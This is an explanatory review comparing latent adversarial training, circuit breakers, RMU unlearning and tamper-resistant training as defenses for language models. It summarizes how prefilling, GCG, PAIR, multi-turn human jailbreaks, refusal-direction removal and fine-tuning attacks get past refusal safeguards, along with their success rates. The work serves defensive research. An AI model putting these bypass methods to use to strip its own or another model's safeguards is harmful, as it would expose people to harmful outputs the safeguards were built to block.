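# Latent adversarial training compared with circuit breakers and other representation-level defenses

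## Why some defenses act on a model's internal representations

Developers train large language models to decline harmful requests, but attackers keep finding ways around that training. Latent adversarial training (LAT), circuit breakers, representation engineering and tampering attack resistance (TAR) are meant to improve on it by changing a model's internal processing as well as its answers. The versions for language models date from 2023 and 2024. Most direct comparisons between them use models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the results may not hold for larger models.

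### Activations, refusals and attacks

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts one token after another. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token. Researchers call this list an activation or a representation. The residual stream is the running activation that each layer reads from and adds to. Activations change with every prompt, while the weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model runs.

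The standard safeguard is refusal training, in which developers fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller dataset) to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what it was trained to refuse. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) lists many kinds of jailbreak, including persuasive text, assumed personas, encoded prompts, pictures made of typed characters and unintelligible strings. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

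An attacker can also tamper with a model by changing its weights or activations directly, most often by fine-tuning, to undo its safeguards. Anyone can do this to a model whose weights are public. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the defining challenge for the safety of such models.

In ordinary adversarial training, an algorithm searches for a change to the input that pushes the model toward a bad answer, a training step adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well on the altered input, and the cycle repeats. Fixing a failure this way generally requires examples of it, and nobody can search every possible input. Casper and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarially trained models still failed on attacks unlike those in training, and one case in which a classifier stayed somewhat vulnerable to the same method that had produced its training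 attacks. This may be partly because models learn surface features of the training examples instead of the intended concept.

### The suppression hypothesis

A more basic worry is that fine-tuning, adversarial or not, largely suppresses unwanted capabilities without removing them. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) start from this view in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. The usual comparison of fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around largely unchanged abilities comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*.

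Jain and colleagues experimented on small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance, because they had either compiled a program into the weights or trained the model on strings from an artificial grammar. In one task, they took a model that could count how often a certain letter occurred and fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so a model could get every training answer right by counting the old letter and adding a constant. That added step is a simple example of a wrapper. Deleting a few weights or neurons often restored the original ability, as did a few steps of further fine-tuning, and a linear classifier could still read the old answers from the activations. Fine-tuning also brought back earlier abilities in language models trained on short children's stories. All of these models are small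 and simple by current standards, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis about chat models than as a finding about them.

Newer evidence from real chat models supports much of the hypothesis and complicates the rest. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with three models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For every weight, they estimated how much less likely the model would be to produce a harmful answer if that weight were zero. They then deleted the weights that mattered most for harmful answers and little for ordinary tasks. Deleting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights sharply reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks and modestly impaired other abilities, mostly instruction following.

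The pruned models could still refuse, recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. When the researchers instead deleted the weights responsible for refusal, the models could still produce harmful answers. This is close to the wrapper image, in which refusal blocks access to a capability that remains in the model. But Orgad and colleagues also found that the weights responsible for harmful answers were much easier to separate from useful ones in safety-trained models than in the same models before safety training. So safety training seems to reorganize a model's internals to some extent, even where the refusals it produces are easy to bypass.

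### Reading and steering activations

If the problem lies inside the model, one response is to work on its activations directly. The tools for this come largely from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which proposed studying and changing a model's behavior through directions in its activations, without first tracing the role of single neurons.

The first step is to find a direction in the model's activations for a concept such as honesty. A researcher runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they call for honest behavior, records the activations, and subtracts one from the other within each pair. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, called a reading vector. The dot product of this vector and a new activation gives a score for how strongly the concept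 is present. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough.

Zou and colleagues tested the idea on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model chose the right answer 31.0% of the time under standard scoring, while a truthfulness direction read from its activations picked the right answer 55.0% to 58.9% of the time, depending on the examples behind it. The activations held information that the model's own answers did not reflect. (The paper abbreviates its reading method, linear artificial tomography, as "LAT". It has nothing to do with latent adversarial training.)

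Reading a direction from a model's activations establishes only a correlation. To show that the direction affects behavior, a researcher has to change the activations along it and watch the output, which is also how one steers a model. The simplest way is to add or subtract a control vector while the model runs. Another is to project the direction out, so that the activations have no component along it. However, a fixed vector pushes every input the same way, and computing a new one for each input slows the model down.

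Zou and colleagues therefore also moved the steering into training. They attached small trainable matrices to the model and trained them to make the model's activations match the original activations plus the desired shift. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, was a distance between activations and did not depend on which words the model produced. RMU and circuit breakers both build on this step.

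### From unlearning to circuit breakers

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) uses an activation loss to target dangerous knowledge. Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. The method, from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), uses a forget set, which for biology consisted of research papers related to hazardous topics, and a retain set of harmless text.

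In an early version of the paper, the method was called CUT and was still based on a control vector. The researchers gave the original model the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", each followed by a keyword such as "bioterrorism", and took the difference between the two activations. Training then pushed activations on hazardous text in the novice direction.

RMU as researchers now use it drops the novice and the expert. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes the current form, in which the target is simply a random direction *u*, fixed in advance and scaled up by a constant *c*. Writing *h* for the activation at a chosen layer, the two parts of the loss are, on average over each dataset:

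- forget loss: ‖h_new(x) − c·u‖² for hazardous text x
- retain loss: ‖h_new(x) − h_original(x)‖² for harmless text x

The forget loss disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text by pushing its activations toward a random target, while the retain loss keeps its processing of other text unchanged. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that pushing activations toward a random target lowers the model's confidence in every next token, so the model produces wrong or nonsensical answers.

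Circuit breakers extend this approach from dangerous knowledge to harmful output in general. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents the method as an expansion of RMU. The main version, representation rerouting (RR), keeps the retain loss, but instead of using a random target, it turns the activations behind harmful output away from their original direction. LAT instead trains the model to behave well while an adversary perturbs its activations.

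### What the methods assume

These defenses assume that many different prompts lead to the same harmful output through similar internal states. If that is right, a defense that acts on those states doesn't need to anticipate each prompt. In the circuit breakers paper, Zou and colleagues make the strong claim that the representation behind a harmful output is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". Developers would then need good coverage only of harmful outputs, which they can list and generate, unlike attacks.

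Casper and colleagues make a slightly different case for LAT. They argue that the space of inputs is vast, while a model's inner layers hold a more compressed and abstract version of it, so a failure that is hard to trigger with text may be easy to trigger by perturbing activations. The perturbations stand in for inputs that nobody has thought of yet, not for an attacker who can reach the activations. Some perturbations produce states that no real input could, but Casper and colleagues accept this because it lets training reach failures that a search over text would miss.

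TAR applies a related idea to weights by training a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, in the hope that it will also resist real ones. O'Brien and colleagues consider circuit breaking combined with LAT algorithmically similar to TAR, and say the key difference is what the simulated attacker can change.

There is fairly good evidence that different kinds of harmful answers share internal states. Orgad and colleagues found that deleting the weights behind one kind of harm, such as writing malware, also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

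*JailbreakLens* (2024) examined seven jailbreak methods on Llama and Vicuna models and found a common pattern in which jailbreaks move a prompt's representation toward those of harmless prompts. A defense that looked only for harmful-looking prompts would miss them. This is a reason to act on the activations that arise while the model writes its answer, as circuit breakers do. However, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that a lightweight classifier can still tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts by their internal representations.

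Known attacks produce similar internal states in an undefended model, but this does not show that the defenses work. Other attacks might succeed through different internal states, and an attacker who optimizes against the defended model is searching for such attacks.

The assumption supports two claims that evaluators can test separately. One, the transfer claim, is that a defense holds against attacks it wasn't trained on. Evaluators can test this by running attacks not used in training, and a single reliable attack that takes little compute would be strong evidence against it.

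The removal claim is that a defense eliminates the harmful capability rather than hiding it. Zou and colleagues make this claim for circuit breakers, describing the aim as removing a model's ability to produce harmful outputs. A defense could satisfy the transfer claim but fail this one if it blocked every known prompt but a short round of fine-tuning could restore the ability. Evidence on RMU gives some reason to doubt removal. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note, found that the method works largely by flooding the residual stream with "junk" on hazardous prompts. Removing the junk direction mostly restored coherent answers and recovered part of the knowledge.

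The removal claim is also the harder of the two to test. Feng, Xu and colleagues point out in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model. If someone fine-tunes a defended model on virology papers and it then answers virology questions, it may have learned the answers from the papers. If the ability returns after only a few fine-tuning steps, it was probably there all along. Fine-tuning on unrelated text also makes it less likely that the model learned the answers during the test. O'Brien and colleagues run some of their tests this way, using general encyclopedia articles that are unlikely to teach much about pathogens.

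It also matters whether a defense removes a model's ability to produce harmful answers or the knowledge behind them. In pruning experiments by Orgad and colleagues, the models stopped producing harmful answers but kept much of the underlying knowledge. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the models' ability to produce such answers, though some of the restored answers had the form of harmful advice without usable content.

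### How researchers measure success

Researchers report most jailbreak results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. A low rate may only mean that the attack was weak. HarmBench provides a standard set of harmful requests and attacks, and a classifier that judges the answers. Evaluators still choose which attacks to run, so a good HarmBench result covers only those attacks. Zou and colleagues limit their claims for circuit breakers to single-turn conversations.

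StrongREJECT is an automatic grader that scores how harmful and useful an answer is, so an answer that complies but contains nothing usable scores low. Sheshadri and colleagues checked its results by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks it had marked as successful were false positives.

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP-Bio. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that it has 1,273 four-choice biology questions. The questions cover knowledge adjacent to bioweapons and leave out the most sensitive material. Random guessing scores 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can score well above chance without knowing any biology. Li and colleagues add that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since the model may lack the reasoning to turn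 facts into a working plan.

Two further benchmarks measure whether a defense harms a model's other abilities. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, so its average can change little even when a model loses its knowledge of a whole subject. When Li and colleagues applied their method to a 7-billion-parameter model, overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but scores in virology and computer security fell steeply.

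MT-Bench grades the quality of conversation over several turns. It does not directly test whether a defended model has started to refuse harmless requests, so that needs a separate check. Sheshadri and colleagues used a single-turn variant, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in the circuit breakers paper.

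## How LAT, circuit breakers and TAR each train a model

LAT, circuit breakers and TAR all fine-tune an existing model and include a loss that preserves its behavior on harmless text. All three also train the model on harmful text, but only LAT and TAR do so against a simulated attack.

### Latent adversarial training

LAT treats a model as two functions in sequence. The function *f* turns a prompt *x* into activations at some layer, and *g* turns those activations into probabilities for the next token. LAT leaves *x* unchanged and adds a perturbation *δ* to the activations, so *g* computes the probabilities from *f(x) + δ*.

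In targeted LAT, each training example consists of a harmful request, a harmless answer *c* (usually a refusal) and a harmful answer *r*. Sheshadri and colleagues used Zephyr-7B, a model tuned mainly for helpfulness, to write the harmful answers, and told Llama-2-7B-chat to write the refusals. Writing P(r) and P(c) for the probabilities of the two answers given *f(x) + δ*, training alternates between two steps:

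- attack: change *δ* to minimize −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c)), keeping ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε
- defense: change the weights to minimize −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r)), with *δ* still in place

The defense loss is the attack loss with the harmful answer and the refusal swapped. An optimization procedure, called the adversary, makes the harmful answer likely, and the model then learns to refuse despite the attack.

The L2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is the ordinary length of the perturbation, and ε is its maximum. Without this limit, the adversary could overwrite the activations completely, and the model would learn to refuse in states that had nothing to do with the prompt. Projected gradient descent searches for δ by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that most reduces the attack loss, then shrinking δ back to length ε if it is longer.

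Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and ε is 1. If the gradient step gives a perturbation of (1.2, −1.6), its length is 2, so the projection halves it to (0.6, −0.8). Adding this to the activation gives (3.6, 3.2), which points in nearly the same direction as (3, 4). The weight update makes the model more likely to refuse from the perturbed activation, but the loss doesn't require it to stop computing (3, 4) for this prompt.

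Real activations have thousands of numbers, and LAT's settings vary between implementations. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reimplements targeted LAT with a perturbation bound of 6.0, 16 gradient steps per attack and four weight updates after each attack.

The adversary usually perturbs several layers at once, with a separate bound on the perturbation at each layer. After some experimentation, Sheshadri and colleagues settled on four evenly spaced layers, using layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 in their jailbreak experiments. They perturbed only the activations at the prompt's tokens, because the attack and the defense use different answers to the same prompt.

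To preserve the model's other abilities, they also trained it on harmless conversations without perturbation. For Llama-2, they used ordinary fine-tuning. For Llama-3, they penalized the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions had moved from those of the original model, and found that this generally worked better.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained their jailbreak-resistant models with LAT, refusal training and embedding-space adversarial training, which perturbs the vectors that represent the input tokens before the first layer. The results for these models therefore reflect all three methods. The combined training needed about nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training alone, but each run took less than 12 hours on one GPU. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that LAT can be hard to tune, since the choice of data, layers and perturbation size matters a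 lot.

In untargeted LAT, the earlier version, the adversary only makes the desired answer less likely, so training doesn't need examples of harmful answers. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared it with targeted LAT on Llama-3-8B, the untargeted version did about as well against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

Targeted attacks also have a drawback, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*. Each attack pushes a given prompt toward one fixed harmful answer, while real jailbreaks produce many kinds of answer, including role-play, code and hypothetical scenarios. Their method instead learns several perturbation directions at an early layer, chosen so that each causes a large shift at a deeper layer and the shifts differ from one another. It then trains the model to refuse under all of them. In their tests on 7- and 8-billion-parameter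 models, this adversary produced more varied harmful answers. The criticism only concerns variety within each prompt, though, because the harmful answers in a targeted LAT dataset differ between prompts.

### Circuit breakers

Representation rerouting (RR) works with two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other has small trainable matrices, called LoRA adapters, attached to its layers. Both copies process the same text, and the loss compares their activations, *h_original* and *h_new*:

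- rerouting loss: ReLU(cos(h_original(x), h_new(x))) for text x from the circuit breaker set
- retain loss: ‖h_original(x) − h_new(x)‖₂ for text x from the retain set

The cosine of two activations is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so turning an activation past a right angle does not lower the loss any further.

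The activation is again (3, 4), but this time the text is harmful. Before training, both copies compute this activation. The dot product is 25 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 25/(5 × 5) = 1 and the rerouting loss is 1. If training changes the new copy's activation to (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0 and the loss falls to 0. The activation (8, −6) would also give a loss of 0, because the cosine ignores length. On harmless text, the retain loss for the same change would be the distance between (3, 4) and (4, −3), about 7.1.

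At step *t* of *T*, the total loss is α(1 − t/2T) times the rerouting loss plus α(t/2T) times the retain loss. The two coefficients start at α and 0, and both end at α/2. The retain loss matters little at first because the two copies of the model are still nearly identical, but it matters more once rerouting has begun to disturb the model.

Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

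Circuit breaking depends heavily on its training data. Zou and colleagues built the circuit breaker set by having a model without safety training write harmful requests and answers. They removed examples that closely resembled the HarmBench requests they would use for testing. The retain set contained ordinary conversations, along with harmless requests that sound harmful.

If a model already refuses harmful requests, a request in the training data may activate the refusal mechanism instead of the processing that RR is meant to disrupt. For Llama-3, the researchers therefore removed the requests from the circuit breaker set and kept only the harmful answers. They also added refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing as it normally did. Without those refusals, attacks succeeded even less often, but the model's MT-Bench score fell from 8.0 to 7.7.

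The choice of a cosine loss over RMU's random target was partly practical. The random target needs a scaling constant that takes a lot of tuning, and training with it failed to converge on Llama-3-8B. The cosine loss was more stable and kept more of the models' abilities. On Mistral-7B, however, the RMU loss lowered attack success further than the cosine loss did, though it also reduced conversation quality more.

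### TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, designed TAR for models with public weights and built two versions, one to restrict hazardous knowledge and one to protect refusals. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start from a model with an initial safeguard, which doesn't need to resist tampering.
2. In an inner loop, simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful data for up to 64 steps.
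3. Measure a tamper-resistance loss on the attacked model.
4. Go back to the weights from before the attack and update them to reduce that loss, along with a retain loss.

Training then repeats steps 2 to 4, 750 times for hazardous knowledge and 100 times for refusals. Writing θ for the weights, the objective is to minimize

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ),

where E is an average over simulated attacks and the two λ values set the balance between resistance and ordinary ability.

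*TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing defenses against tampering, classifies TAR as meta-learning. Meta-learning usually searches for starting weights from which a few steps of training lead to good performance, whereas TAR searches for weights from which an attacker's training makes little progress.

An exact update would have to trace how every change in the starting weights alters the whole simulated attack, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters. TAR uses a first-order approximation instead. It treats the attacked weights as the original weights θ plus a constant, so it can compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones. To save more computation, it also treats points along a single simulated attack as separate attacks of different lengths. Even so, training an 8-billion-parameter model took eight GPUs.

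A fine-tuning attacker reduces cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct next token. Using the negative of the attacker's cross-entropy as the tamper-resistance loss would train the model to keep it high, but this can make training diverge because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

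They had more success with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. Entropy has a maximum, reached when every token is equally likely. Training the attacked model toward high entropy eventually blocked the simulated attacker throughout the attack, not only at the start. For refusals, they used the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), which rewards the model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer after the attack.

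TAR is only partly a representation-level defense, because its adversary changes weights and its tamper-resistance loss depends on the model's output. One representation-level part is Random Mapping, the initial safeguard in the knowledge version. It assigns a fixed random vector to each token of hazardous text and trains the residual stream at every layer to align with that vector, much as RMU does with a single vector.

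Random Mapping is largely responsible for TAR's low WMDP-Bio score before any attack. Without it, the model scored 47.3%, compared with 28.1% for full TAR. The simulated attacks provided most of the resistance to fine-tuning.

Like RMU's, TAR's retain loss penalizes the squared distance between the model's activations on harmless text and those of a frozen reference copy. It also includes the ordinary language-modeling loss on the same text. In the refusal version, which starts from Llama-3's existing refusal training, the retain loss is the only part of TAR that acts directly on activations.

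### How the procedures differ

| Method | What the simulated attacker changes | Training goal on harmful text | Likely output when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted LAT | Activations, within a length limit | A refusal despite the perturbation | Refusal |
| RR | No simulated attacker | Activations at right angles to the originals | Incoherent or irrelevant text |
| TAR (hazardous knowledge) | Weights, by fine-tuning | Maximum uncertainty about the next token after an attack | Incoherent or wrong answers |
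| TAR (refusal) | Weights, by fine-tuning | A preference for refusing after an attack | Refusal |

LAT attacks the activations, but its loss depends only on the answers that follow, so the model can reach a refusal by any internal route. RR does nearly the opposite, constraining the activations without specifying what the model should answer. Zou and colleagues mention steering harmful activations toward a refusal direction or an end-of-text token, but leave this for later work.

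Under attack, RR models often begin a harmful answer and then switch to meaningless text before revealing anything dangerous. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025), which proposes a competing defense, reports that models with circuit breakers often give answers that are inconsistent with the user's request or irrelevant to it. This may not matter much when the user is an attacker, but someone whose harmless request triggers the defense by mistake gets no explanation.

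Garbled answers also complicate evaluation, because a search for phrases such as "I can't help" will miss them. Zou and colleagues therefore also checked perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, when they measured how often their models rejected harmless requests. They suggest that a system could detect from the activations that a circuit breaker has triggered, then stop the output and show an ordinary refusal message.

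O'Brien and colleagues combined circuit breaking with LAT at six layers of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, taking four adversarial optimization steps for each training step. They left TAR out of their experiments because training it takes a lot of compute and is easy to get wrong.

This combination resembles TAR in that both run an attack in an inner loop and a defense in an outer one, but their attackers differ substantially. A LAT perturbation applies to one prompt and has a limited norm. TAR's attacker changes the weights, which affects every prompt, and is limited to a set number of training steps. Resistance to one kind of attacker may not carry over to the other.

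### Measurements inside the trained models

To check whether RR had changed activations as intended, Zou and colleagues gave models the opening words of a harmful answer and compared activations with and without circuit breakers at each token. In Llama-3-8B, the cosine similarity between the two began to change sharply while the model was still reading those words. The change appeared from layer 10 onward but not at layer 5, as expected from a loss applied at layers 10 and 20.

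The activations also often grew much larger in norm, although the loss does not require this. In one test on Mistral-7B, the researchers disguised a key word by putting hyphens between its letters, and the circuit breaker took effect only after the model had started writing. In this test, the cosine fell only slightly while the activations in later layers grew dramatically. The growth may therefore cause some of the disruption, along with the change in direction, somewhat like the "junk" that RMU adds to the residual stream. The evidence comes from only a few prompts, and it does not show that RR removes the underlying capability.

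Sheshadri and colleagues wrote that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the hope that LAT removes the internal mechanisms behind harmful behavior, and they left the study of mechanisms to later work.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied how LAT changes the way a model represents refusal. They compared the standard Llama-2-7B-chat with two further-trained versions, one trained with embedding-space adversarial training and the other with untargeted LAT at layer 4. Their findings may not hold for targeted LAT or for other models.

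Abbas and colleagues recorded each model's activations on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted one from the other within each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to measure how much of the variation in these differences lay along a few directions. The top two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the LAT model, compared with about 54% in the standard model and 49% in the embedding-trained one. Much of the gap came from the second direction, which accounted for about 20% in the LAT model and about 5% in the others. LAT had concentrated refusal in fewer directions, whereas the researchers had expected it to spread refusal across more.

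A more concentrated representation could be easier to attack. To test this, they computed a refusal vector for each model, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions at layer 14. They then removed that direction from the activations at every layer and counted how often the model still refused 520 harmful requests:

| Model | Own vector removed | Standard model's vector removed | LAT model's vector removed |
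|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Llama-2-7B-chat | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| With embedding-space training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| With LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to an attack built from its own activations. The LAT model had the lowest refusal rate when each model was attacked with its own vector, but its confidence interval overlaps the standard model's.

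But the columns for a single vector show that the LAT model refused at least slightly more often than the others when the researchers removed either of the two shared vectors. The margin was small for the LAT model's own vector, which was the most damaging one for all three models. LAT seems to have produced a cleaner refusal direction, which makes attacks on any of these models more effective, and the LAT model's low score against its own vector comes at least partly from the quality of that vector.

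## Comparisons on jailbreaks and backdoors

RR and LAT both sharply reduce jailbreaks in their developers' tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An outside test found the same for automated single-prompt attacks, but people who talk to the models over several turns get past both defenses much more often.

### The developers' own results

Zou and colleagues tested representation rerouting (RR) with plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while the MT-Bench score barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00. They also built Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. Its average ASR was 0.8%.

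Sheshadri and colleagues tested their models on plain requests and five attacks. The model they trained with LAT gave harmful answers to 6.8% of prefilling attacks, down from 48.8%, while its MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Refusal training alone had already cut the prefilling rate to 13.5%, so LAT and the embedding-space training used with it account only for the further drop to 6.8%. They helped more against PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt. Refusal training alone raised the PAIR rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, but adding both methods lowered it to 3.3%.

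The two papers share four tests. GCG, in the third row, uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens to add to the prompt.

| Test | Undefended, RR paper | With RR | Undefended, LAT paper | With LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 12.4% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 19.7% | 0.9% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 48.8% | 6.8% |

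These figures cannot show which defense is better. Both papers started from the same model, but the rates they report for the undefended model differ by a factor of about two on three of the four tests, because they used different requests, attack settings and graders. The relative reductions are also inconclusive, since RR looks better on prefilling and LAT slightly better on GCG.

Both papers also compare their method with R2D2, which trains a model against GCG attacks. On Mistral-7B, GCG succeeded less often against R2D2 than against RR (7.8% against 11.2%), but prefilling succeeded far more often (46.9% against 4.9%). This is good evidence that RR transfers better to other attacks than training on one attack does. On Llama-2-7B, LAT matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

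RR depends on which harms its training data covers. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, each model best resisted requests from its own category, and training on narrow categories such as cybercrime generalized less well to other categories than training on broad ones. They also tested RR on a model that could call software tools, using 100 requests for harmful actions. Even when they forced the model to begin a tool call, it complied at least 83% less often than the baselines.

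### A direct comparison with human testers

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested RR and LAT on the same base model with the same 240 HarmBench requests. They also tested Cygnet and DeRTa, a method that trains a model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer.

The comparison used six automated attacks on each defense except Cygnet, whose weights are not public. Two used the model's internals and four used only its outputs. The combined score counts a request as jailbroken if any of the six attacks succeeded.

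The human testers were experienced professionals who worked through a chat interface, so they could not see the model's internals or write the beginning of its answers, but they could continue conversations over many turns. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first tester succeeded only in part, a second started from scratch. A reviewer checked each reported success, and a third tester tried again if the reviewer rejected it. GPT-4o then judged the remaining successes. It could reject successes but not add any, so the human rates are conservative.

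| | RR | LAT | DeRTa | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single automated attack | 5.4% | 5.8% | 35.0% | not tested |
| Any of six automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | not tested |
| Human testers | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |

Automated attacks succeeded on nearly the same number of requests with RR and LAT, 20 and 24 out of 240. Human testers succeeded on about 124 requests with RR and 181 with LAT. This suggests that RR is harder to jailbreak in conversation, but the group of testers changed during the project and their skill varied, so part of the gap may come from who tested which model. However, successful jailbreaks took longer on average with LAT (17.3 minutes) than with RR (13.9 minutes), which is evidence in LAT's favor.

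Li and colleagues also warn against comparing the human and automated rates directly. Human testing costs orders of magnitude more, and the testers had several turns while the automated attacks used one. On the other hand, a real attacker could spend much longer than 30 minutes and would probably care about a few requests, not 240.

About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks needed more than one turn. Zou and colleagues had claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations, which is consistent with this result but leaves out a common way of using a chat model. Automated scores can also be a poor guide to how a model will do against human attackers. Cygnet did better than RR in Zou and colleagues' automated tests but worse against people.

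Li and colleagues ran a separate test on a Llama-3 model trained with RMU to unlearn hazardous biology. They turned 43 WMDP-Bio questions into open-ended ones and gave human testers 240 hours in total. The testers' success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and did not change the model's weights, so they probably did not supply the missing knowledge themselves. This is evidence against the claim that RMU removes knowledge from the model.

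### Newer comparisons

Attacks on a model's activations are a harder test than text prompts, though they matter mainly for models with public weights. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found that the robustness first reported for RR did not hold under a stronger attack of this kind, and that the weakness was not unique to RR.

*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) extends circuit breaking with a method called CRL. CRL draws harmful activations toward their common average and keeps harmless ones away from it, whereas RR does not control where harmful activations end up relative to other activations. A second version of CRL adds a simulated attack on the activations during training, much as LAT does.

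They compared both versions with RR and with RepBend, another extension of circuit breaking, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The text attack was a stronger variant of GCG, and the embedding attack changed the vectors that represent the input.

| Defense | Text attack, HarmBench grader | Embedding attack, HarmBench grader | Embedding attack, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 100.0% | 90.2% |
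| RR | 13.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| RepBend | 11.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| CRL | 0.0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| CRL with simulated attack | 3.8% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

CRL generally did better than RR, but the results depend heavily on the grader. The embedding attack succeeded against RR 90.2% of the time according to HarmBench and 29.3% according to StrongREJECT. Simko and colleagues think this is because the HarmBench classifier tends to judge an answer by its opening words, even if the rest is nonsense. Many of RR's answers are garbled in this way, so the HarmBench figure probably overstates how much usable harmful content the attack obtained. On Mistral-7B, the choice of grader changes which defense looks better. CRL had a lower attack success rate than RR on StrongREJECT (34.2% against 41.5%) but a higher one on HarmBench (97.6% against 85.4%).

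The ranking of defenses also depends on the attack settings. In one of the six configurations of the embedding attack, the success rate measured with StrongREJECT was about 20% against RepBend and 2% against RR. In another, it was 2% against RepBend and 12% against RR. An evaluator who ran only one configuration could have found either defense stronger. The embedding test covered only 41 requests, so the difference between the two CRL versions in the last column is five successes versus two.

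Simko and colleagues did not test LAT, but *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) used it as a baseline for its own method, ReFAT. ReFAT removes the refusal direction from the model's activations, instead of searching for a perturbation, and trains the model to refuse anyway. Finding that direction takes only a few extra forward passes, so training uses about a tenth of the compute that LAT does, by the paper's count.

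The method came out of an experiment on undefended models, in which Yu and colleagues found that four jailbreak methods all shifted activations against the refusal direction. When they restored the activations along that direction to their usual values for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. This supports the assumption that different jailbreaks act through similar internal states.

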